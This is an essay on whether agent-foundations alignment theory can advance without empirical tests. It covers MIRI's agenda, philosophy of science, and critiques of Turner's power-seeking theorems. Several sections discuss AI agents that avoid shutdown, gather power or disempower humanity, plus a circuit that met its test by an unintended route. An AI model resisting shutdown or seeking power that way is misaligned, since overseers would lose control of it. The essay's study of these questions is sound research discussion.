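# Empirical Feedback Loops as a Test for Foundational Alignment Theory

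## What foundational alignment theory is, and what would count as checking it

Foundational alignment theory is a branch of AI safety research in which researchers try to define agents, goals and concepts mathematically, so that people can understand an advanced AI system before anyone builds it. Alignment here means getting a system that may be smarter than its makers to reliably pursue beneficial goals. The oldest part of the field is agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of agency (goals, beliefs, decisions, concepts) that would hold for any agent, biological or artificial. So far the field has produced mainly definitions, theorems and lists of open problems. Its members and critics disagree about whether such work can advance without an empirical feedback loop, in which researchers derive a prediction from a theory, measure a real system, and can revise the theory based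 on the result.

### What agent foundations tries to define

The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that published a technical agenda in December 2014. According to a 2016 update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI put "Agent Foundations" in the agenda's title to distinguish it from a second agenda that would run in parallel.

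In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a precise statement of the problem a powerful system should solve, and an explanation of why that particular system will solve it, before anyone trusts the system. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but the problem can be stated earlier, which they illustrated with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the end. Nobody can build the full tree, but it shows what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of the ideal solution for intelligence in general.

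They wanted it to be general because in 2014 nobody knew how engineers would build a smarter-than-human system. So they chose problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. A theorem about one architecture loses most of its use once engineers abandon that architecture. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) compares the theory he hopes for with Newton's mechanics. He also argues for working on theory because people may get only one chance to build such a system safely.

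The best formal model of an agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, leaves out much of what a real agent faces. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so that simpler environments count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, interacts with it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in mind. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can modify itself. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems under four headings: decision theory (how such an agent can choose at all), embedded world-models (how it can model a world too large for it to represent in full), robust delegation (how it can make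 a more intelligent successor that will not turn against it), and subsystem alignment (how it can avoid developing parts with aims of their own).

Agent foundations was MIRI's main work for only a few years. MIRI's timeline dates that focus from 2013 and shows a move to more engineering-heavy research in 2017–2020. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to the June newsletter of MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. Their complaint was about speed, and the newsletter cites no prediction that had gone wrong.

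By then the work had spread. Altair had been doing it independently since 2022, and in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* he estimated that his group, Dovetail, had about two full-time staff that year. Tamsin Leake founded another group, Orthogonal. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists agent foundations alongside several related areas, including natural abstractions, where researchers seek a theory of how minds form concepts and how one mind's concepts translate into another's. Agent foundations remains a small field. Iliad planned for about 35 people at the third conference in its series, according to *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*.

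In 2026 several of the former MIRI researchers regrouped at Resolution, a large new nonprofit. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat among the team's members. Resolution's founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn) to alignment. Resolution now employs both researchers who mostly prove things and researchers who mostly measure things. Its founders describe good science as a loop in which researchers build a theory to explain experiments, use it to make predictions, and test those predictions.

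### The parts of an empirical test

A historical example from astronomy shows what such a loop consists of. The theory was Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. A mathematical consequence is that a planet under the pull of given bodies follows one definite path, but the laws do not specify which bodies exist. To apply the equations to Uranus, astronomers needed bridging assumptions, the extra premises that connect an idealised object with something measurable. They assumed that the solar system had only seven planets, that no force besides gravity mattered, and that their telescopes were accurate. Only then could they name a quantity to measure, the position of Uranus in the sky on a given night.

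The observed orbit of Uranus did not match the predicted one, so astronomers had to choose which assumption to revise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, they kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

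Alignment theory depends much more on bridging assumptions than Newtonian mechanics does. Newton's equations describe a planet to a good approximation, but a trained neural network may be quite different from the object in the theorem. Singular learning theory, for instance, describes Bayesian learners, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. Theorems about natural latents (hidden variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another, and that an observer can recover from any one part) don't specify what counts as a part, so the experimenter has to decide. In each case, someone has to add a premise that the mathematics does not contain, and then find a quantity a computer can calculate to stand in for the one in the theorem.

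### Four kinds of check

When people say that evidence supports a theory, they may mean that the theory predicted a measurement, that it explains one after the fact, that a tool built on it works, or that someone has proved a theorem.

Predicting results in advance is the most respected way to check a theory, and a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), shows why. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 outcomes before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Both now assert the same sequence on the same evidence, but almost anyone would rather bet on the second person's prediction for the hundredth flip, because that person seems to have a reliable method. A successful forecast rules out the possibility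 that the theorist bent the theory to fit the data, but the theory may still be false, as Newton's was when astronomers used it to find Neptune.

Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that philosophers disagree considerably about how much it matters whether a hypothesis came before the data. Working scientists tend to assume the question is more settled than it is. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing irrelevant in itself. In his view, a hypothesis proposed before seeing the data usually has independent grounds, and it is those grounds that support it.

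Explanation after the fact can therefore be good evidence. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws a large number k of tickets from an urn of black and white ones, putting each one back, and counts r black ones. They then propose that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to r/k. The data produced this hypothesis and also support it very well, because the background model leaves only one number open. A theory of neural networks usually leaves far more open, such as which layer to examine, which training run to use, and what threshold counts as a sudden change. The more of these choices a researcher makes after seeing the data, the weaker the evidence from a good fit. Requiring a fit still rules out theories that contradict the known facts, which is worth something, but many rival theories remain.

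A working tool is the check that engineers care about most. It shows that a procedure succeeds under the conditions in which people tried it, but not that it succeeds for the reason the theory gives. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who set a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. This circuit would have passed a test for oscillation, but a designer would have been wrong to take that as support for a textbook model of the circuit.

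A long run of successes also doesn't guarantee that the next result will be a success. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should only ever print 1, and whose code nobody can read. Some programs of length L print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such delay grows with L faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no feasible amount of observation is enough. Trained networks may behave much better than the worst case over all possible programs, but an argument that they do must rest on something other than the run of successes.

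Proof is the remaining kind of check. Unlike an experiment, it can show that a design fails without anyone running it, and no later experiment could overturn the result. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that may take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each action would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5. The reason involves the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If the agent proved this sentence, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true. The second half would also be true, because its premise that the agent takes the $10 would be false, and in logic a false premise implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable,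 it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself, so the agent finds a proof of it and takes the $5.

A proof applies only where its assumptions hold. Under certain assumptions, mathematicians can show that AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the guarantee doesn't cover any machine that someone could build. A proof alone does not close this theory-practice gap between a correct theorem and a method that succeeds on real systems. Resolution's founders, who value theory highly, concede that their own theories and proofs will be toy versions of the real problem, so a further empirical test could always add confidence to a formal proof.

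### Why a failed test may teach nothing

One might hope that failure, at least, would be clear. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained why it often is not. Gillies sets out the logic as a schema. Let T be the theory, A the bridging assumptions (philosophers of science call them auxiliary hypotheses) and O the predicted observation:

If T and A, then O. But not O. Therefore not both T and A.

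The experiment shows that the combination contains an error, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (Duhem, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem (1954) thought that sciences without a mathematical theory faced less of this difficulty. Later philosophers mostly extended it to every science. Alignment theory is mathematical, so it has the problem on either view.

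A failed prediction is weak evidence against a theory when the assumptions connecting the theory to the experiment are doubtful. Suppose a researcher assigns a 50 percent probability to a theory and a probability a that its bridging assumptions are all true, independent of the theory. If the theory and all the assumptions are true, the predicted result is certain. If any of them is false, the prediction fails with some fixed probability, regardless of which is false. After a failure, the theory's probability is (1 − a)/(2 − a). If a is 99 percent, the theory's probability drops from 50 percent to about 1 percent, which is close to a refutation. With three independent assumptions at 80 percent each, a is about 51 percent, and the theory's probability drops only to about 33 percent. With five at 50 percent each, it drops only to about 49 percent.

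The orbits of Uranus and Mercury both disagreed with Newton's predictions. For Uranus, the fault lay in the bridging assumption about which planets existed, and astronomers resolved the mismatch by postulating an unseen planet, which they then found. They tried the same repair for Mercury, postulating a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun, but no such planet existed. The fault was in Newton's theory, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. The mismatches alone could not have shown whether the theory or the bridging assumption was wrong. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart because they could test the assumption separately, by looking for the extra planet.

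Researchers who study neural networks can often do something similar by testing a measuring method on a small model for which they already know the right answer before applying it to a large network. If the method passes, a later failure on the large network is stronger evidence against the theory, though this assumes that the method still works at the larger size.

### Three questions to ask of any test

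One question is whether the prediction was fixed in advance. A dated record is the best evidence that it was, but timing is not all that matters. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and many philosophers still count the explanation as a genuine success because he did not use the anomaly in building his theory. The question also applies to the bridging assumptions. If a researcher predicts a jump but decides how large a rise counts as one only after seeing the curves, the prediction was only partly fixed in advance.

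To count as a check, an experiment must be one the theory could have failed. Karl Popper held that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to turn out wrong. For experiments on neural networks, judging this risk is mostly a matter of comparison. If an untrained network would have given the same result, or a much simpler theory would have predicted it, the test carried little risk.

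Another way to assess a check is to ask whether its result changed the theory. A success need not change anything, but it should be possible to name a result that would have. After a failure, it matters which part of the theory was revised and what the revision led to. Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of propositions that its members keep throughout, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to fit the data. He accepted changes to the belt if the new version predicted some new fact, as the revised model of the solar system predicted a planet in a particular place. He considered a programme whose adjustments never yield such a prediction to be, to that extent, pseudoscience.

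## Why critics say theory without checks drifts

Lakatos's standard applies to programmes that make predictions and sometimes get them wrong, and most work in agent foundations has not reached that stage. Its critics rarely claim that a theorem is false. They worry that a researcher could prove correct theorems about the wrong thing for years and never find out. Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, blames human psychology, saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep returning to reality. If each step of an argument independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, an unchecked chain of ten steps holds up about 35 percent of the time, and a chain of twenty about 12 percent. Proof removes the risk from the deductive steps, but not from claims such as "this definition captures what people mean by a goal."

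### More elegant theories than apt ones

Mathematicians can write down many consistent theories of agency, but few of them will describe real agents. One critic put the ratio at a million failures for every model that predicts well. Another participant in the debate thought this far too high, since a careful modeller usually ends up with a handful of candidates. But even a handful is a problem without data, because researchers then have to choose between them by taste.

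Intelligence may also not fit any simple theory. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in 2018 by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they cannot write a simple equation for a given organism's fitness because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold it find it natural to expect an ideal decision theory, or to consider contradictory preferences very bad even when they cause no visible harm. Ngo doubted this view because intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks.

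Demski replied that he leaned towards the fitness side, but that the answer mattered little. The theory of evolution explains a great deal without a formula for fitness, and he would welcome a theory of agency like that. Ngo then narrowed his objection. He said fitness is a useful concept, but "perfect fitness", the limit of an organism that lives forever or has endless offspring, may not make sense. He suspected the same of perfect rationality, and thought MIRI had mostly studied that limit. Demski partly agreed, but cited logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. It is meant to describe reasoners with limited computing power. Demski conceded that it still needs an enormous amount of computing power, because its designers started with an ideal reasoner and worked down. Ngo would rather start with how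 real minds work.

Ngo's views have since moved somewhat towards general theory. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he holds that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment work. He still wants evidence from outside the mathematics, but he now expects it to be relevant to a single set of principles.

### Success on the theory's own terms

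In 2017 Daniel Dewey assessed highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for its attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders. He expected the end product to be a set of axioms chosen because they were desirable in themselves or had desirable consequences. A theorist could meet that standard without describing any machine that anyone will build.

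Dewey agreed that formal models such as AIXI were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that some design mistakes in advanced AI would be catastrophic. But he had looked for cases where someone used a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix an AI system's behaviour, or to design a better system, and had found none. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, which he considered much weaker support. He acknowledged that perhaps too few people had tried, and wrote that serious attempts were the most likely thing to raise his confidence.

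He gave this research about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it reached maturity while little other alignment work took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent after considering the alternatives, above all training systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve. He also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm against the work, but he saw a problem with that argument, because MIRI's decision theory had few advocates among philosophers and he thought it was good philosophy.

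Even with his estimate at 10 percent, Dewey wanted some of the work to continue, partly because hardly anyone else would fund it. Others have since made complaints like his about applications. In 2023, critics of natural abstractions research objected to how few experiments it had produced.

### Assumptions that drop out of sight

In 2026 a researcher new to agent foundations wrote that reading it sometimes felt like studying continental philosophy at college, and compared it to the work of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Freud had pointed psychology in a useful direction, but later empirical work failed to support many of his specific claims, and researchers dropped concepts such as the superego. Lacan instead built more theory on Freud's, with its own symbols, graphs and equations for the self, language and desire. His readers could spend years learning the notation without finding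 a stated premise to test.

The critic's example from alignment was Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch began with an employee who keeps work separate from personal life. Later in the same series of posts, he defined a boundary as an approximate, directed version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. The critic liked the employee example but distrusted the precision of the mathematical definition. The definition rests on the premise that an employee's boundary and a set of screening variables are the same kind of thing. Anyone who builds on the definition inherits that premise, and someone who starts from the definition will not easily notice it.

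Commenters objected that the post accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formality, and that it gave few examples of either. Both objections seem fair. The critic proposed a modest remedy, which was for theorists to state their assumptions as explicitly as possible, ideally as axioms. This would expose hidden premises to argument, but an explicit axiom can still be false.

The most useful comment came from someone who had ended a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo by asking whether any of this matters. The commenter asked why nobody has applied these theories, which are intended for any agent, to existing AI systems. One question was whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory or logical induction in its forward passes, the runs of the network that each produce the next piece of text. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were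 fixing the output of every copy of its own decision procedure. The commenter also asked whether Gemini is an infra-Bayesian reasoner, which works with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and whether Claude finds natural abstractions. Most of the papers the commenter had seen only recorded a chatbot's answers to decision puzzles, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. A serious attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because researchers might learn why the mathematics doesn't help.

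The question about ChatGPT is hard even to begin answering. Functional decision theory specifies which action to take, given a model of what else depends on one's decision procedure, but not what pattern of activity inside a network would count as having such a model. Someone has to supply an assumption linking the two before an experiment can start. Researchers have found workable assumptions of this kind for a few other theories, so the commenter's complaint is too broad for the field as a whole, but it fits decision theory well.

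### Names that promise more than the theorem

In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI programmers against labelling parts of their programs "understand" or "goal". A programmer who does this has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised programmers to call the main loop G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

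Mathematical definitions carry the same danger. A theorem about a quantity called "power" remains true if someone renames the quantity, but many readers will remember only the word. The power-seeking theorems of Alex Turner and his co-authors are a good case study because the proofs are sound, their limits are documented, and Turner later criticised how he and others had used such results.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

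Since the 2000s some researchers have argued that agents with very different goals would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Sceptics answered that the argument projects human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle this dispute with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

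They worked with Markov decision processes. Such a process has a finite set of states, and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total of discounted reward. They defined the power of a state s as

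POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so the POWER of that state is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so this agent has more POWER.

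These figures depend on how the rewards are distributed, and a reward function that rewards only shutdown would reverse them. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most reward functions" that did not assume a particular distribution. They took an arbitrary reward function and considered all its permutations, meaning all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. For example, an agent might have to choose between a left-hand room and a right-hand room, with no way back. The right-hand room contains a copy of everything in the left-hand room, plus something extra. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes right strictly better. Each permutation that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many permutations favour right as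 favour left.

A similar argument applies to shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Shutdown is one long-run outcome, and if the agent can reach several others, an optimal policy avoids shutdown for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to be caught can reach a single "game over" state or thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

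This result could have been different. Turner and colleagues also constructed a small environment in which one move leads to more POWER than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" describe optimal policies, but the networks engineers train are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged. They also cautioned that the agent can observe only part of its environment in many real tasks, and that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They left extending the theory to learned policies for future work.

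Another gap, besides optimality, is that going from "most permutations" to "most trained systems" requires assuming that training is about equally likely to produce any of the permutations. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some are more likely than others, and adds in its discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026) objects to this assumption in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone may value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making crime any more likely.

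This is a good objection to reading a count of permutations as a probability. But Thorstad also expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data to reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues guessed that it may be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Neither guess follows from the theorem, and choosing between them would require evidence about what training actually produces.

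The argument about shutdown also relies on an assumption about what counts as a state. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this conclusion is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

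A commenter on an earlier version of the paper raised a related case, in which each state also records every action the agent has taken so far. The environment works as before, but its map becomes a tree that branches in the same way everywhere. With independent random rewards, every state then has equal POWER. The prediction therefore depends on how someone describes the environment, and the theorem doesn't specify which description to use.

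In the theorem, "power" means being well placed to achieve a range of goals. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this sense to save the whales. The paper only conjectures that seeking such power leads to taking resources away from people, and it admits that there was not yet a formal understanding of when seeking POWER disempowers others. Yet it also says that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". One reader complained that the title alone could give the impression that the paper had proved a central argument for existential risk.

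### How Turner revised the theory, and then his view of it

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaced the requirement of optimality with retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its parameters, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose that, for every parameter setting that leads to shutdown, three different swaps each produce a setting that avoids it, and that no two of the resulting settings coincide. Then at least three-quarters of the settings avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli proved this bound for a toy environment in which the earlier theorem had guaranteed only half.

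Turner and Tadepalli explain in their abstract that they revised the theory because the real world is not fully observable and trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. The first paper had already stated both limitations, so they repaired the theory by examining its assumptions, without waiting for an experiment to fail. The revised theory covers many more decision procedures, but its results still rest on counting parameter settings. Whether gradient descent produces the different settings in even roughly equal proportions remains an empirical question.

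Turner later became more critical. He now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, and says the first paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system tries to get. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a network's parameters. The trained network may pursue something else, and it need not represent reward at all. Turner added a disclaimer to the paper. In a later essay, he listed "power-seeking", "reward", "agents" and "optimal" among terms that distort thinking in the field, and suggested researchers replace them, at least in their own heads, with clumsier, more literal phrases. One commenter answered that people with enough technical experience learn to ignore the connotations. That may be true of specialists, but a reader who knows only the title can still be misled.

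Turner still finds the theorems beautiful, and thinks we can learn something from them about systems that do choose actions for the sake of particular outcomes. But he rejects using arguments like these to predict what ordinary training will produce. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that there was no good evidence or argument that future language models would become an existential threat without anyone directing them to a large-scale task. He worried more about people building agents out of such models and giving them large projects, and about states misusing AI.

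### What the defenders reply

Some defenders say that critics are asking for tests too early. Soares answered Dewey by pointing to Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory gave later engineers the right tools. In his view, AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He also argued against waiting, using the example of the C programming language. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that small decision was still causing security flaws decades later. If early choices in AI design are as hard to undo, theory developed after the first failures may come too late.

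The precedents are real, but people choose them from among the theories that succeeded, so they don't show how often an untested theory turns out well. Shannon's information theory also gave engineers a number, the capacity of a channel, that they could compare with the performance of a real telephone line. Defenders need a case in which a theory went for decades without any such check and then proved apt. Altair, in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field fits neither the usual model of science nor that of mathematics. Slow progress also does not refute the field. A critic concedes in *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* that people tend to fail at the task and abandon it without showing that it is impossible.

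Defenders of theory also reply that most experiments don't produce useful results either. They say that nearly all empirical safety work has unknown relevance to superintelligence, and that much of it studies whatever is easiest to study. They would rather work on a problem whose solution might help, even if they mostly fail, than solve one that is unlikely to matter. This is a serious argument about which questions to choose, but it does less to answer the worry about drift. An experimenter whose prediction fails usually learns that something was wrong, if not what, while a theorist can go on proving things about an unsuitable definition without noticing the problem.

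The hardest objection for critics to answer is that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist. Present models may be a poor guide to it, especially if AI systems go on to invent new kinds of AI. Dewey himself expected some failures to appear only in very capable systems. Other researchers think later systems will inherit a good deal from current ones, so current models provide at least some evidence about what later systems will be like.

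The two sides may not need to settle this, though, if a theory is supposed to hold for every agent, because it then has to fit today's agents as well as future ones. A clear failure on a current model would be evidence that the theory is not universal, although a success would not show that it will hold for a superintelligence. Defenders can respond that current language models are not really agents, but then they need a definition precise enough for an experimenter to tell which systems are.

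## Why some researchers say a theory of agency needs no experiments

Alex Altair agrees that agents are a real-world phenomenon, but he can't think of an experiment that would help him understand them. In *Agent foundations*, posted in August 2025, he writes that being asked about his experiments feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He could invent an experiment that sounded relevant, but only as a formality.

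### Altair's argument

Altair thinks agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, just as a program is the same on any machine that runs it. A theorist could therefore study the abstract structure of agency without examining particular agents. But he adds that nobody is sure yet which abstract structure is the right one. This is a large qualification, because knowing that a structure doesn't depend on its material isn't enough to identify it. The rules of chess don't depend on what the pieces are made of, but nobody could work them out by thinking about board games in general.

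His next two premises are that powerful agents don't exist yet and that current AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He expects powerful agents to be deadly by default, so he thinks building one to learn from it would not be worth the danger. He is happy for other safety researchers to experiment on current models, because they have different questions, such as how to interpret those models.

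Finally, Altair thinks the field lacks understanding, not data. Chemists needed a lot of data because everyday experience is compatible with many different theories of matter. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) but don't know which phenomena will follow, such as what fraction of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence. He believes existing knowledge contains the answers, much as axioms and definitions settle whether a conjecture is true. For knowledge of the real world, he thinks his decades of life and his conversations with other researchers are enough.

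Instrumental convergence is an awkward example for Altair. The power-seeking theorems left open how often training produces each kind of goal. The training algorithm, the data and the starting weights determine this, but nobody knows how to derive it from them, and the easiest way to find out may be to train many networks and count. Mateusz Bagiński, whom the argument partly persuaded, suggested in the comments on *Agent foundations* that agency might resemble other complex systems, where people can prove some results but have to observe or simulate the rest. Another commenter reversed Altair's description, saying that researchers already know roughly what will happen, namely extreme optimisation by a powerful agent, but don't know the laws behind it.

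In his replies, Altair made a more modest claim. By "experiments" he had meant things like running PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and not all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for concrete ways to apply it. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. So he is claiming that experiments are premature, which is much easier to defend than claiming they are irrelevant.

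Until then Altair relies on other feedback. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* he keeps a list of examples that a definition of optimisation or agency should handle sensibly, including a ball rolling down a hill, a cap keeping water in a bottle, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and humans. The list can expose a bad definition, such as one that counts everything as an optimiser. But Altair knew the examples beforehand and judges the results by his own intuition, so passing is weak evidence that a definition is right. One reader of the agenda asked how anyone would know whether the work was making progress. Another replied that Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory, and that demanding quick feedback pushes researchers towards whatever is easy to study. Altair set himself rough deadlines of three years for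 enough material for a paper and six for a substantial body of results. But these measure only output, so he could meet them even if his definitions fit nothing.

### What Turing needed from experience

Altair's model for the field is computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. In 1936, before any electronic computer existed, Alan Turing defined an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and proved that some well-defined questions are beyond every such machine. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have done this, even though he had humans as examples of general-purpose computers, because nothing in his life pointed him towards the concept. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, the nineteenth century, could have worked it out without inventing the transistor. On this view, a theorist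 needs enough experience to find the concept, but little more after that.

Altair also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters corrected him. Turing was working on the Entscheidungsproblem, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable, and his practical work on computing machines came later. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction makes Turing's work more purely theoretical, but it also makes him a worse precedent for agent foundations, because he had a precise mathematical question to answer, while agent foundations is trying to describe a phenomenon precisely so that engineers can control it.

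Turing did have something to observe, because in 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. He defended his definition of computability by describing such a person, who writes on squared paper, takes in only a few symbols at a time and has a finite number of states of mind. He could also check his definition without a laboratory, by comparing it with Alonzo Church's. Church had defined computability in a quite different way, using a calculus of functions, and Turing proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. When independent definitions agree like this, the result probably reflects more than one person's preferences.

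Agent foundations has no equally convincing result for rival definitions of an agent. Altair does report a small convergence among the mathematical tools. His *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* (2025) surveys several branches of mathematics that describe things happening over time, and notes that two of them, stochastic processes and measure-preserving dynamical systems, are essentially the same subject from different perspectives. This is encouraging about the tools, but it doesn't establish which of the systems they describe are agents.

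Experience with real computers has changed what people want from the theory of computation, though not which functions are computable. An anonymous critic of Altair's post pointed out that an algorithm can run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and still be useless because the constants are enormous. An algorithm can also be useful even if its worst case is very slow. In 1972 mathematicians proved that the simplex method, a standard way to solve allocation problems, can need exponentially many steps, but engineers had already used it for more than twenty years and found it fast on almost everything they tried. Theorists later developed a new kind of analysis to explain why the slow cases rarely came up in practice.

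Altair also cites quantum computing as a theory that people developed before they had the machines, but this example raises a problem for his first premise. Given enough time, an ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, but a quantum computer can factor large numbers in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. What a machine can do in a reasonable time therefore seems to depend on physics that physicists learned from experiments. Real agents have limited time, so independence from the material may hold for ideal agents but not for the ones people build.

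### Test cases that already exist

The anonymous critic, a self-described outsider to AI safety, replied to Altair's post. They conceded that nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, but argued that researchers can study humans, who are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and AI models, which are cheap to question repeatedly. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. They quoted Nate Soares's expectation that the first minds humanity makes will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate component that holds the goal. Such systems would be closer to humans and current models than to an ideal agent.

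They also disputed the claim that no data is missing. Humans resemble agents in some ways and not in others, and a theorist who wants to align AI models needs to know how far those models resemble agents. Altair can't determine that from his life experience for a model he has never examined.

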